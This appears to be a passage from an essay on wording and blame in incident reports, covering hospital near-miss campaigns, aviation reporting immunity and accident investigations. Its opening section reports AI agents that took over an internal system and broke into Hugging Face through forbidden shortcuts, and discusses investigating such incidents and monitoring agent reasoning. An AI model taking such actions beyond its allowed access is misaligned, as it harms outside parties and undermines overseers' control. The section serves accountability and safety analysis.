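A week after OpenAI's announcement, METR published a proposal for investigating such incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* explains that investigators would first establish which models took part, which safeguards were active, how the agents' reasoning changed and whether they tried to deceive anyone. They would then look for the cause in training. Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful results, and some training runs may have rewarded the behaviour that later caused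 harm. To find out, METR wants independent researchers to run the models, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. In the most thorough investigations, they would remove parts of the data to see how the model's behaviour changed.

If a report attributes the break-in only to a weak test environment, the company will strengthen the environment. It may then give the same model to customers, whose systems have their own weaknesses. Leaving out the model's tendency to take forbidden shortcuts would mislead those customers, just as leaving out the restart would mislead a regulator.

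A company should nevertheless investigate before calling a model "misaligned". *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post by researchers who investigate models' motives, warns that a bad action is not enough to show misalignment, because the model may have had a benign reason. A model could misunderstand which systems its task allowed it to touch. According to the post, researchers who have investigated worrying behaviour have largely found benign explanations. A company that writes "misaligned" in its first announcement may therefore be guessing, even if it turns out to be right.

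Tucker and colleagues reject this line of inquiry, writing that the incident "is not a case of misalignment" and that an agent's written reasoning is only plausible text, from which nobody should infer intentions. But their own explanation, in which a fixed goal and weak rules made a harmful shortcut logical, is close to what many researchers mean by misalignment. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents off the internet, so they did something their developer did not intend. The written reasoning can also help predict what an agent will do, even if there is no mind behind it. Singh reports that OpenAI later tested its current monitoring of such reasoning on records of the incident and found that it would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. OpenAI was not running that monitoring at the time, which reflects the company's own decisions.

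A single sentence can describe both the company's decisions and the agents' actions: OpenAI restarted the tests after learning that agents had taken over an internal system, and the agents then broke into Hugging Face, which OpenAI had not intended. Companies also decide how to train their models, so tracing a model's behaviour to its cause will often lead back to the developer. Outside groups tend to describe both too. IAPS writes of gaps in "alignment and control", and Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that many risks depend as much on the procedures around a model as on the model itself.

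In practice, though, investigators have limited time to divide among the descriptions. OpenAI invited METR to assess "the model behavior observed during the incident". The agreed scope excluded how well the safeguards had worked and how well OpenAI had investigated. Singh adds that METR stood by its main conclusions but acknowledged that, while drafting and redacting its report, it had worried about whether developers would invite it back. This case is the best evidence for Nguyen and colleagues' view that a focus on the model can protect a company. The protection came more from OpenAI's influence over what the investigators could examine than from the word "misaligned".

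### Where the two cases part

Someone who wants companies named can accept that blame-free wording draws more reports from nurses and engineers and still doubt that it makes companies more candid. Nguyen and colleagues note that nearly everything the public knows about the break-in comes from a few accounts by OpenAI, Hugging Face and the outside researchers whom OpenAI let in. The public would therefore lose a good deal if blunt wording made companies disclose less. But subpoenas could recover some of that information, and it is unclear whether wording affects candour at all when the penalties stay the same.

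Protecting employees is consistent with both the case for blame-free wording and the case for naming the company. Nguyen and colleagues find it telling that OpenAI fired three researchers who had raised alarms about its internal processes. A safe harbour for the company is much harder to reconcile with accountability. At a Senate hearing in September 2026, the chairman, Josh Hawley, suggested that the rule for AI developers should be "if you break it, you pay for it". Under that rule, a company that reported promptly and fully would still have to pay for all the damage it caused.

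The least certain claim is that wording changes who people hold responsible. Hawley's hearing was titled "Rogue AI" (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*), but he still wanted developers to pay. *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents* (Toh, 2026) uses the same word and asks the government to examine systemic failures. Public Citizen's *AI Cybersecurity Incidents Show Self-Regulation Can’t Work* uses the phrase "a rogue OpenAI model" to introduce a demand for binding rules. Brinsa writes that the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission refuses to treat AI agents as independent actors. All of these people follow AI policy closely and probably had firm views about OpenAI before they chose their words. A juror or customer hearing of the incident for the first time might be easier to sway.

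## Do softer words bring in more reports? The hospital evidence

Supporters of blame-free wording expect softer terms to bring in more reports. Hospitals have tried this for more than twenty years, mostly by giving near misses a friendlier name. The best-known attempt is the Good Catch programme at the M. D. Anderson Cancer Center in Houston. From December 2005, the hospital asked nurses on five wards to report "good catches" instead of "near misses" or "close calls". Reports of potential errors rose by 1,468% during the six-month pilot, according to *Patient safety tool guide to increasing reporting of potential medical errors*, a trade-press article from Becker's ASC.

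A rise of 1,468% means 15.68 times as many reports as before. The pilot is usually said to have collected 2,744 reports, which implies a baseline of 175. If those 175 came from the same five wards over an equally long period, the average ward went from about six reports a month to about three a day. In *26,000 Close Call Reports*, Simmons, Mick and colleagues describe the starting volume only as low. They worked on the programme themselves, and their account shows that much more than the name was new.

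### What else changed in Houston

In October 2005, two months before the pilot, the hospital opened its close-call reporting system to all wards and put an icon for it on every computer desktop. In the pilot, wards competed as baseball-themed teams with names such as the Hazard Hunters. Every accepted report earned the team a point, scoreboards went out each week, and the leading teams won a pizza party after six months. The vice president of nursing served as league commissioner, visited the wards and handed out pins. Nurses also received training, with definitions and examples of close calls, and weekly updates on what the hospital was doing about their reports.

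Each ward also got an end-of-shift safety report. According to *Enlist staff to find system flaws before errors occur*, it helped nurses identify concerns from the shift and reminded them to submit a report. A reminder like this could raise the number of reports considerably, because a nurse who corrects a wrong label at ten in the morning may well have forgotten it by the evening.

The new name and the game always came together on the wards, so nobody can separate their effects. The timing suggests the game mattered a good deal. Simmons and colleagues counted 25,921 reports between December 2005 and July 2007, with a dramatic increase each time a new season began or new wards joined. The name didn't change between seasons, so it can't explain why reports jumped when a new one started.

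The campaign told nurses about "good catches", but the form they filled in used the term "close call". In M. D. Anderson's *Close Call Reporting System* (2008), a video for staff, a member of the safety team tells viewers to click "Enter a Close Call". The new name may still have encouraged nurses to start a report, but it wasn't what they saw when they decided how much to write.

Training could account for part of the rise too, because staff who learn what a close call is will notice more of them, whatever the tone of the form. The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality's *Close-call reporting systems may be underutilized in identifying potential medical errors* describes an experiment in which 68 doctors, nurses, pharmacists and physician assistants sorted ten scenarios into errors and close calls. Half of the participants read definitions first. Those without definitions classified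 77.1% of the errors correctly but only 62.9% of the close calls. The overall results imply that those with definitions classified roughly 77% of the close calls correctly.

The hospital had a sensible reason to choose "good catch" over "near miss", which acknowledges the error but not what the nurse did to stop it. "Good catch" goes further than blame-free wording by adding praise, but it works only when somebody prevented the harm. The nurse in the morphine example can't call the overdose a good catch, and she has far more reason to be afraid of reporting than a colleague who spotted a wrong label.

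### Flags, catches and smaller rises

A programme at the Baylor Medical Center in Grapevine, Texas, covered errors as well as near misses. Managers compared a hazard to a pothole. Staff could drive past it, drive into it, or "plant a flag" so that someone would repair it. According to *Changing flags, potholes to reporting errors, misses* (2003), reports rose from about 15 a month in 1999 to 150.

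Baylor changed nearly as much at once as Houston did. It gave out free lunches and cinema tickets, put two vice presidents in charge, sent hospital leaders round the wards to ask what was going wrong, and replaced five confusing forms with one online form. Departments also competed for a $150 pizza party, which went to the one with the largest percentage increase in reports. This favoured departments that had reported almost nothing before.

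The largest of these campaigns produced a much smaller rise. In 2017, 45 hospitals in Arkansas ran a Good Catch campaign, and near-miss reports rose by 47%, according to *Good Catch Initiative* (2019) by American Data Network, which organised the campaign. The network reports an average of 246 extra near misses a month, which works out at between five and six more per hospital, on a baseline of about 12.

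Some of the Arkansas hospitals had not been tracking near misses, so they first had to design forms for reporting them. Hospitals also offered rewards, and one chief executive promised a paid day off each quarter for the best catch. The organisers concluded that steady communication motivated staff more than prizes did, and they did not single out the name as a motivator.

*Promote a Culture of Safety with Good Catch Reports* (Wallace, Mamrol and Finley, 2017) gives further examples from Pennsylvania. One hospital, UPMC Hamot, reported an increase of about 30%. A children's ward at another hospital started a "Great Catch" programme, and its good catches rose by 240%. Across the state, reports of good catches rose by 61% between 2005 and 2016, from 33,777 to 54,472. The managers interviewed for the paper ran programmes that began in 2012 or later, so hospitals may have been reporting more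 near misses for other reasons.

Reports therefore rose by 30%, 47%, 240% and 1,468% under nearly the same two-word name. This spread would be odd if the name caused most of the increase, and is easier to explain by differences in prizes, forms and starting levels. The true range is probably wider, because a hospital whose new name made no difference has little reason to publicise it. Wallace and colleagues chose their interviewees from hospitals that already had a programme, and every one of them reported an increase.

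### Feedback instead of a new name

If other changes can raise reporting as much on their own, less of the increase can be credited to the name. *The Safety Action Feedback and Engagement (SAFE) Loop* (Seferian, Berdahl and colleagues, 2025) describes an intervention that kept the old terms at a 915-bed hospital in Los Angeles. Nurses choose one type of drug error that worries them, and safety staff ask them to report it for a set period. The staff then investigate the causes and tell the nurses what will change.

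In the first test, on two wards in early 2019, reports rose from an average of four a week to ten, and the share that were near misses rose from 6.25% to 47%. Near-miss reports therefore increased from about one a month to nearly five a week, roughly 19 times the earlier rate. That is a larger proportional increase than Good Catch achieved, even though the nurses were still reporting "near misses".

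This figure needs as much caution as the one from Houston. A share of 6.25% is one report in 16, so a few extra reports could produce an enormous percentage increase. Seferian and colleagues picked wards with engaged nurses and an interested manager, followed them for seven weeks, and had no comparison group. Safety leaders also asked specifically for near misses. The study still shows that a many-fold increase can occur without any change of name.

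By contrast, reports fell during a longer pilot on a third ward. Nurses there submitted 48 reports of drug incidents in the six months before the pilot and 41 during it, although a reorganisation had more than doubled the number of full-time nurses. The nurses had chosen to focus on errors involving the drug-dispensing machine, and reports about it fell from 18 to 8.

Investigators nevertheless identified 21 factors that contributed to errors at the machine. Seventeen came only from interviews, one only from a written report, and three from both. The machine stood in an open area by the nurses' station, and people interrupted whoever was using it so often that nurses had stopped thinking of the interruptions as something to report. Managers put up a "quiet zone" sign and deferred non-urgent calls from families during the morning drug round.

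Seferian and colleagues suspect that nurses spoke more freely in unrecorded conversations with neutral outsiders than they would in a report their supervisors would read. They also think the interviews may have replaced some written reports. If they are right, who will read an account matters more than the words at the top of the form.

Other hospitals have raised reporting with similar mixtures of changes. AHRQ PSNet, a US government website about patient safety research, summarises a project in nine intensive care units where staff had trouble using the online form. Reporting rose in six of the units after the hospitals dealt with this and other barriers. A 2015 systematic review, *Factors that influence the recognition, reporting and resolution of incidents*, includes two regional hospitals in Australia where nurses and doctors reported significantly more after training, new ways to report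 and better feedback.

Some projects combine feedback with friendly names, so their results can't be used as evidence for either one. In *Utilizing the Safety Huddle to Empower Residents as Safety Stewards (USHERSS)*, doctors, many of them still in training, went from five reports a month to 30. They had started holding short safety meetings, and their hospital tracked each programme's reports on a dashboard and ran a "Great Catch" scheme that paid out money for education.

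### Blame inside the reports

The studies so far concern the words hospitals use to ask for reports, but many of the reports themselves are harshly worded. At Virginia Commonwealth University, Feeser, Jackson and colleagues (2021), in *When Safety Event Reporting Is Seen as Punitive*, had three experts read 513 safety reports from the first half of 2019. The experts classed a report as punitive if it seemed to blame an individual. They rated 25% of the reports punitive, 68% non-punitive and 7% unclear.

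Punitive and non-punitive reports tended to cover different subjects. Employee behaviour was a focus of 38% of punitive reports and 2% of non-punitive ones, and communication was a focus of 41% and 13% respectively. Non-punitive reports were more often about equipment (19% against 4%). Feeser and colleagues conclude that non-punitive wording better identifies the factors behind a safety problem. Their results fit that view, but a report's subject may have determined its wording. Few people would blame a colleague for a broken monitor, while it is hard to report that a doctor won't answer calls without seeming to blame the doctor.

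The study can't show whether gentler wording brings in more reports, because it examined only reports that people had already filed, 513 in all. Measuring that effect would require knowing what staff left unreported and whether different wording would have led them to report it. A ban on blame might even reduce the number of reports, because some people who used the system to complain about a colleague might not have filed a report if the hospital had told them to leave the colleague out.

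The hospital gave its reporting system a gentle name, the Patient Safety Net, or PSN. Staff turned it into a verb for being reported by a colleague, and the study's title includes the complaint "I've Been PSN-ed!" New terms could also become accusatory on any ward where a report leads to trouble. "Good catch" is safer only because it normally describes the person who files the report.

According to Relias Media's *Error reporting does a turnaround*, HealthSystem Minnesota's old form for drug errors was punitive and not anonymous. A team replaced it with a half-page form asking for the time and place, a brief description and the patient's response. The team wanted to know how the system had failed the individual, rather than how the individual had failed the system. This is closer to a test of wording than a baseball league is, but the new form was also shorter and anonymous, and a nurse afraid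 of dismissal would care much more about anonymity than about tone.

### Fear, time and feedback

Surveys can't isolate the effect of wording either, but they help show how much of the problem softer wording could solve. Simmons and colleagues cite an earlier study that identified four reasons why nurses don't report drug errors: fear, disagreement about whether an error occurred, the way managers respond, and the effort involved. Softer terms might reduce the fear and perhaps the disagreement, but they don't change how managers respond or how much effort a report takes.

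One large recent survey of why nurses do or don't report comes from a single hospital in Nanchong, China. *Perceived reporting-system function, reporting barriers, and formal near-miss reporting* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analysed answers from 2,200 operating-room nurses. Of these, 1,551 had seen at least one near miss in the past year, but only 31% of those had formally reported any. The most common barrier was fear of blame, which 63% of all the nurses said kept them from reporting, followed by lack of time (57%) and fear of damaging relationships (56%). Only 23% agreed that they received feedback after reporting, the lowest figure for any of the 20 questions.

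Li and colleagues then compared nurses who had reported with those who had not. Reporting was most strongly linked to how well the reporting system worked, which they measured by asking whether nurses knew how to report, found it easy, got feedback and believed that it prevented harm. Nurses who rated the system one standard deviation higher had 2.19 times the odds of having reported. In a group where 31% had reported, that would correspond to an increase to about 49%. A score for barriers, which combined fear with lack of time and other obstacles, had a weaker link in the opposite direction, which would correspond to a decrease from 31% to about 23%.

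These are associations from one questionnaire. Nurses who report are the ones who get feedback, so reporting may improve their opinion of the system as well as result from it. Li and colleagues checked this by leaving out the feedback question, and the link remained. After adjusting for the other scores, they found no clear link between reporting and safety climate, a score that included whether errors met with a fair, non-punitive response. Fairness may still matter, because the scores overlapped considerably and nurses in a fair hospital will usually be less frightened.

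Reviews of other settings also find that both fear and more ordinary obstacles discourage reporting. *Systematic review of patient safety incident reporting practices in maternity care* (2025) lists punitive workplaces as a major deterrent, along with workload and a lack of feedback. *How Were Patient Safety Incidents Responded to, Investigated, and Learned From* reports that English ambulance staff described a pervasive culture of blame in the past and said they now felt supported to report. They described a change in how their organisations treated them, which is much bigger than a change in wording.

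Nurses sometimes leave near misses unreported for reasons other than blame. One nurse in *Fix and forget or fix and report* described a colleague who picks up the wrong bag of fluid during a hectic shift, notices and puts it back. Officially, this was a near miss and needed a report. "But we would drown in paperwork if we did that, right?" the nurse said. Calling it a good catch would make the report more pleasant to write, but writing it would take just as long.

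American hospitals also take part in a national survey of safety culture, which covered 284,036 staff at 445 hospitals in 2024. According to AONL's *AHRQ hospital safety culture report shows high teamwork scores*, 64% said that leaders treated staff fairly after mistakes, emphasised learning and supported those involved. The figure for teamwork was over 80%.

The survey is now in its second version, but comparing the two versions can't show how the wording of incident forms affects reporting, because staff use the survey to describe their hospital, not to report incidents. If scores changed when the questions did, that would show how people respond to survey questions. Fear and reporting on the ward could have stayed the same.

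### What a higher count means

Even if a renaming programme did raise reporting, that alone would not make patients safer. The number of reports is the number of events multiplied by the share that staff report. Suppose a ward has 100 near misses a month and staff report 10% of them. If they start to report 20%, the count doubles from 10 to 20, but the ward is no safer. If the ward then halves its near misses, the count drops back to 10. A manager who looks only at the count would miss both improvements.

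As'ad (2026), in *Near Miss Reporting and Organizational Learning in Health Care*, also complains that leaders currently can't tell whether a rise in reports means worse safety or more reporting. In the early years of its safety programme, AHRQ said that it would welcome the detection of more errors and hazards, but that its real measure of success was preventing injury. Wallace and colleagues point out that nobody has established how many reports a hospital should have.

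When American Data Network contacted the 45 hospitals in the Arkansas campaign again, 42% replied, and 63% of those, or about 12 hospitals, said that safety incidents had fallen because of what they had learned from near misses. The organisers counted both a rise in near-miss reports and a fall in incidents as success. Both readings may be correct, but if the incident figures came from staff reports, they may have fallen because staff were relabelling events or reporting fewer of them.

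Report counts also don't measure how useful each report is. In Pennsylvania, a care assistant reported that a bed had rolled although its wheels were locked. Staff checked the other beds on the ward and found that 60% had wheel locks that needed repair, so the hospital inspected and repaired the locks in the whole building. Another Pennsylvania hospital had three times as many good catches for each serious event as similar hospitals, but 98% of the reports were about medication errors, and the hospital reported fewer laboratory mistakes and other problems than its peers.

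Competitions make the count even harder to interpret. A team that earns one point per report has a reason to report trivial events or split one event into several reports. Nothing suggests that Houston's nurses did this on a large scale, and some of their reports were valuable. For example, nurses reported that they kept having to change one type of intravenous tubing because it leaked. The hospital contacted the manufacturer, which found and corrected a faulty weld. But Simmons and colleagues concede that the number of reports was daunting and that few organisations could respond to each one equally.

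Every report also takes staff time. Wachter (2009), in *Is incident reporting effective in reducing medical errors and increasing patient safety?*, argued that medicine had benefited from most of what it borrowed from aviation, but had been wrong to embrace incident reporting without question. On the Society of Hospital Medicine's blog, he estimated that staff at his hospital spent 26,667 hours a year writing, reading and acting on 20,000 reports, or 80 minutes per report. At $60 an hour, that came to $1.6 million a year. He also cited a recent study which found that about a quarter of American hospitals did not pass reports on to leaders or managers. In such a hospital, using softer words to double the number of reports would mostly waste nurses' time.

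### A trial of the words alone

Seferian and colleagues know of no earlier randomised trial of any intervention to improve hospital incident reporting. They are now running one in which 20 wards either use the SAFE Loop or carry on as usual. The trial should show whether the SAFE Loop works as a whole, but it won't isolate the effect of wording, and they expect to have trouble identifying which parts matter most.

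A trial of wording would need to give every ward otherwise identical forms, training, definitions and feedback, with no prizes. Researchers would assign whole wards at random, because nurses on one ward talk to each other and share a computer. On half the wards, the form and all messages about it would use softer terms, such as "good catch" for a near miss and "learning event" for an incident that reached the patient. The other wards would keep "near miss" and "error". The trial should run for at least a year so that the novelty can wear off.

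It would be worth testing a promise at the same time, by giving half of the wards in each group a written commitment that nobody will face discipline for an honest mistake they report. This is a weaker version of the immunity that aviation offers pilots. Some wards would then have softer words, some the promise, some both and some neither. If softer words bring in more reports only when combined with the promise, they probably just remind staff of a policy. If they work without it, a hospital that can't change its disciplinary rules could still benefit from a new form.

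The researchers should measure the share of real events that staff report, not just the total number of reports. Infusion pumps can make this possible by logging doses that someone entered and then corrected. Reviewers can also search a sample of patients' charts for errors that caused harm. If a ward's pumps recorded 40 corrected overdoses and its nurses reported eight of them, the share was 20%, however many other reports they filed.

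The content of the reports matters too, because a softer word can let people leave out the error, as many doctors in Gallagher's survey did. Reviewers who don't know which form a nurse used could check whether each report includes what happened, what the nurse believed at the time, and which conditions made the mistake likely.

How large a trial needs to be depends on how much the wording changes the number of reports. Suppose that an average ward files 100 reports a year, about the rate for drug incidents on the third ward in Los Angeles, and that wards typically differ from this average by 30%. By the standard formula for trials that randomise groups, researchers would need about 50 wards on each wording for an 80% chance of detecting a 20% increase in reports. They would need fewer if they adjusted for each ward's earlier reporting rate. To detect a doubling, they would need only about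 five wards on each wording, the number of wards Houston began with.

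## How aviation protects people who report, and whom it leaves exposed

The hospital campaigns changed names, forms and prizes but rarely the penalties for a mistake. American and Danish aviation regulators did change the penalties, by promising not to punish people who reported their own mistakes, though the Americans later withdrew one such promise. Comparing reporting before and after those changes gives some idea of whether legal protection matters more than gentle wording.

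### How the American system works

On 1 December 1974, TWA flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia and all 92 people on board died. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), that airline warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines.

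In 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can fine pilots and suspend their licences, started a voluntary reporting programme. The programme offered immunity, but the FAA collected the reports itself, and the programme failed. Eisenbraun (1980), in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*, attributes the failure partly to mistrust among pilots, who believed that the FAA had manipulated or left out data they had supplied for an earlier study. The FAA then asked NASA, which does research on aviation safety but has no power over licences, to receive the reports. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976, and reporting rose roughly tenfold, according to testimony that Eisenbraun cites.

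The current rules are in Advisory Circular 00-46F, the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021). A pilot who climbs above her assigned altitude, for example, can describe the event on a NASA form and put her name and contact details on a separate strip. Anyone else can also report, including controllers, flight attendants, mechanics, dispatchers and drone operators. NASA staff first check each report for signs of a crime or an accident. They send reports of crimes to the Justice Department and reports of accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates them. The FAA also receives both kinds, with the names still attached.

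With any other report, NASA stamps the date on the strip that identifies the pilot, returns it to her and keeps no copy. An analyst may phone her first if something is unclear. Staff then delete anything else that could identify her or the other people involved. NASA (2021) says it also protects companies' identities. The FAA has promised not to ask for these reports, and a federal regulation bars it from using them to punish anyone.

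The pilot can use the returned strip if the FAA learns about the climb in some other way, perhaps from radar. The FAA can still investigate and record a violation, but it waives the fine or suspension if she reported within ten days, the violation was inadvertent, and the FAA had not found her in violation during the previous five years. The waiver never covers a crime, an accident or an event that reveals a lack of competence.

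These conditions leave some people exposed. AIN's *NASA Clarifies Its Aviation Safety Reporting System* (2007) mentions pilots who wrote that they were also reporting on behalf of the first officer. Those first officers had no protection, because only the person named on the strip can get the waiver. Pilots can also find it hard to show that their conduct was "inadvertent," a word that, unlike "unintended" on a hospital form, can determine whether they keep flying. The law firm Shackelford's *Proving Inadvertence to Support an ASRP Waiver of Sanction* describes a case in which the NTSB, which also hears pilots' appeals, upheld a finding that a pilot's conduct was neither deliberate nor inadvertent.

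Because the waiver excludes accidents, protection depends partly on luck. A pilot who descends too early and misses the mountain can report the mistake and keep her licence, while one who makes the same mistake and clips a tree can't use the waiver. A practical defence of the exclusion is that accidents leave damage, recordings and witnesses, so investigators depend less on a confession.

The FAA's wording isn't especially gentle. Its circular uses "violation" throughout and lists "attitude of the violator" among the factors that affect a penalty. Yet ASRS now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has collected over 2.3 million. Linda Connell of NASA told General Aviation News (2012) that immunity was "the big incentive" when the system began. It can't be the only one, because about 42% of reports don't involve infractions, according to the pilots' association AOPA. Some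 of those pilots may have filed as a precaution, but others presumably wanted a hazard fixed.

### What happened when immunity ended

The FAA had tried immunity before. It had encouraged pilots to report near midair collisions since 1959, but came to believe that many kept quiet for fear of punishment and that those who did report often left out useful information. Under its *Near Midair Collision Study* (1968), the FAA promised to take no action against anyone involved in a reported near miss, even if the report revealed a violation. This immunity was broader than today's waiver. The FAA also promised to keep names from the public on request.

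The promise of immunity was meant to last a year. The FAA's *Near Midair Collision Reporting* (1969) extended it to the end of 1971 so that the agency could measure the effect of changes it had made after the study. The FAA then let it lapse. Its *Near Midair Collision Reporting* (1972) announced that immunity had ended but that the agency still wanted reports, and would respond with corrective action "of a positive rather than disciplinary nature".

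This comes close to a test of kind words without legal protection. According to congressional testimony cited by Eisenbraun, reports fell dramatically as a result, and the FAA abandoned the programme because there were so few.

The evidence is weaker than it looks. Eisenbraun gives no figures for the fall, and his source is the president of a business aviation association who was urging Congress to keep immunity in ASRS. Eisenbraun also writes that immunity ended after about a year, but FAA circulars show that it lasted four. Besides ending immunity, the FAA cancelled its postage-free form, and its new instructions asked for the pilot's name and home base without repeating the offer to keep names private. Any of these changes could have discouraged pilots from reporting, but the friendly sentence about positive action evidently did not make up for them.

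A second change, in 1979, meant that one ASRS report no longer protected everyone involved in an incident. Langhorne Bond, the head of the FAA, wanted to end the waiver altogether, arguing that "freedom from self-incrimination is one thing and freedom from accountability is quite another." He complained that the waiver had blocked 116 cases against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, when the FAA completed 324. One airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file whenever they might have come close to a violation.

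Congressman John Burton replied that about 28% of the halted cases had failed only because the FAA did not check with NASA within 45 days, and that another 40% involved faults in the FAA's equipment or procedures. The two sides compromised by keeping the waiver only for the person who reported and allowing the FAA to record a violation even when it imposed no penalty.

Reports kept increasing after the 1979 change narrowed the protection. They rose from about 3,000 a year at the start to 32,000, according to *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1997). However, the new rule gave the captain and the first officer each a reason to file, as Eisenbraun predicted, so the total could rise without revealing any more incidents. Air traffic also grew. The change shows that a reporting system can attract many reports with only partial immunity, but not how many incidents went unreported because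 of the narrower protection.

### Denmark's law of 2001

Danish pilots filed reports in the 1990s even though the authorities could release them to the press or use them in a prosecution. In 1997, freedom of information law forced the regulator to reveal the contents of some reports. Christensen, a director at the regulator, writes in *Learning from Incidents* (2007) that by 1998 the number of reports had fallen to half its 1996 level. Christensen mentions no change in penalties or wording at the time, so the loss of confidentiality is the most likely explanation.

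Danish air traffic controllers were also reluctant to report. In 2000 the chairman of their association explained why on national television, and a parliamentary committee asked to hear more. The following year, Parliament unanimously changed the law to require controllers, pilots, mechanics and airports to report a long list of events. SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* explains that anyone who did so within 72 hours was safe from prosecution and discipline, except in cases of accident, sabotage, gross negligence or substance abuse. The law made it an offence to fail to report or to reveal a reporter's identity, and it exempted the reports from freedom of information requests.

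The best-known result comes from Naviair, which runs Danish air traffic control. In the first year of a new reporting system, its controllers filed 980 reports, up from 15 the year before, according to the Global Aviation Information Network's *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004). But the new system also covered small deviations and technical faults, so a fairer comparison is losses of separation, in which two aircraft come closer than the rules allow. Reports of those roughly tripled, from 15 to between 40 and 50.

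Pilots' reports grew less. Denmark told an international conference, in ICAO's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), that flight reports had risen by more than 75%. Much of that gain may have been a recovery from an earlier fall. If reporting was still at its low 1998 level when the increase began, a 75% rise would have left it slightly below where it stood in 1996, before the regulator had to open its files.

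Other things changed along with the law. People who didn't report now risked a fine. Naviair let controllers report from any computer, set up a department with six investigators, briefed every controller on the new rules, and began telling reporters what it had concluded from their reports. Reporting rose in some hospitals after similar changes. Nobody can say how much of the threefold rise in controllers' reports came from each of immunity, the duty to report and Naviair's own efforts.

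The rise in reporting lasted. Christensen counted 20,722 reports by March 2007, an average of about 3,700 a year. Some of them led to safety improvements. Reports of private aircraft straying onto runways showed that the problem was concentrated at one airport with a complicated layout and many training flights. After a safety campaign, such events fell from 52 in 2003 to 9 in 2006.

The American and Danish cases suggest that protecting reporters matters more than tone. Pilots would not report to the FAA in 1975 even though it offered immunity, probably because they did not trust it to keep its word. The number of Danish reports halved when outsiders could read them. A reporter needs to know what the law promises and who will see the report. This evidence is limited, though, because neither country varied the wording while keeping everything else the same.

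### Where just culture draws the line

The European Union adopted similar protection for all its member states in Regulation 376/2014, which has applied since November 2015. The regulation defines a just culture as one that does not punish front-line operators or others for actions, omissions or decisions "commensurate with their experience and training", but does not tolerate gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts.

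The reference to training means that the same mistake can be protected for one person and not for another. A newly qualified controller who misjudges a rare conflict between two aircraft may have done all that anyone could expect. An instructor who teaches that situation has less of an excuse, although an ordinary slip by the instructor would still be protected. Under the regulation, people lose protection only for wilful misconduct, or for a severe disregard of an obvious risk combined with a profound failure of professional responsibility. In the second case, the conduct must also cause foreseeable damage or seriously compromise safety.

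Employers must not penalise staff for what they report, and governments must not start proceedings over unintentional violations they know about only from a report. National criminal law still applies, so some people can still be prosecuted. In 1998 a Delta Air Lines crew at Amsterdam had to abandon a take-off because a Boeing 747 was being towed across the runway. Dutch prosecutors charged three controllers. The court found them partly to blame but did not punish them. Even so, Eurocontrol, which coordinates European air traffic, linked the case to a 50% fall in reporting, according to the journalist Moxon.

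New Zealand's experience shows that the wording of a law can undermine a regulator's promise of leniency. The country's aviation regulator decided to act only against recklessness, but the aviation statute still penalised carelessness. The Global Aviation Information Network recounts that officials blamed the statute's wording for much of the reluctance to report, and doubted they could convince pilots and airlines of the regulator's policy until Parliament changed the law.

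### Accident reports name companies

Aviation records accidents separately, under almost the opposite rules. Investigators publish their findings and name the airline and the manufacturer. The international standard is Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, maintained by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency. Under Annex 13, the only objective of an investigation is to prevent accidents, not to apportion blame or liability. Any proceedings to decide who was at fault should be separate.

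That rule about purpose does not require investigators to leave anyone out. Annex 13 defines causes to include actions and omissions, and states that identifying a cause does not imply fault or legal liability. In the United States, Congress requires the NTSB to determine a "probable cause" for each accident it investigates.

A recent example is the Boeing 737 MAX 9 that lost a panel from its fuselage over Oregon in January 2024. Workers at Boeing's factory had removed the panel's bolts for a repair and nobody had put them back. In 2025 the NTSB attributed the accident to Boeing's failure to give its factory workers adequate training, guidance and oversight, and found that weak supervision by the FAA had contributed. Most readers would take these findings as assigning blame.

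The NTSB used accountable wording for Boeing but gave the workers blame-free treatment in the same investigation. Boeing could not produce a record of the repair, and senators had been pressing for the names of the people involved. Jennifer Homendy, who chaired the NTSB, warned in March 2024 that the focus on individual workers could discourage them from talking, and she told her staff to protect the identities of those who came forward.

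American law makes such findings less dangerous for companies by limiting their use in court. No part of an NTSB report may be used as evidence in a civil suit for damages over the accident. The board's regulations apply this ban to the report containing its analysis and probable cause, but not to its investigators' factual reports. A jury can therefore hear about the missing bolts but not that the NTSB held Boeing's training responsible. The victims' lawyers have to prove that themselves, though they can use the report to decide where to look for evidence.

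### The 737 MAX crashes

The investigations of the two 737 MAX 8 crashes show how investigators can describe a manufacturer's decisions without ruling on its liability. Lion Air flight 610 crashed off Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both cases, a faulty reading from a sensor on the aircraft's nose led software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly.

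Indonesia's investigators published their report in 2019. It listed nine contributing factors, covering Boeing's decisions as well as what others did. Several concerned the aircraft's design. MCAS relied on a single sensor and was not described in the pilots' manuals, and Boeing had expected crews to recognise and correct a malfunction faster than they did. Other factors included a badly calibrated replacement sensor, gaps in the airline's maintenance records and the way the crew handled the emergency.

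The wording is still softer than the NTSB's. The first factor states that during design and certification "assumptions were made about flight crew response to malfunctions". It does not name who made them and adds that they were consistent with industry guidelines. The report identifies Boeing's role elsewhere, but someone who read only the list of factors would have to infer it.

Ethiopia's investigators reported in 2022 that the MCAS software was central to the probable cause. The NTSB agreed that MCAS belonged in the probable cause but objected that the investigators had written too little about the crew, who it thought could have recovered the aircraft by following existing procedures. French investigators also thought the report neglected the crew's performance. Annex 13 did not settle what to include, so each country's investigators could claim to be looking only for causes and still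 disagree about whether the cause lay with the designer alone or also with the pilots.

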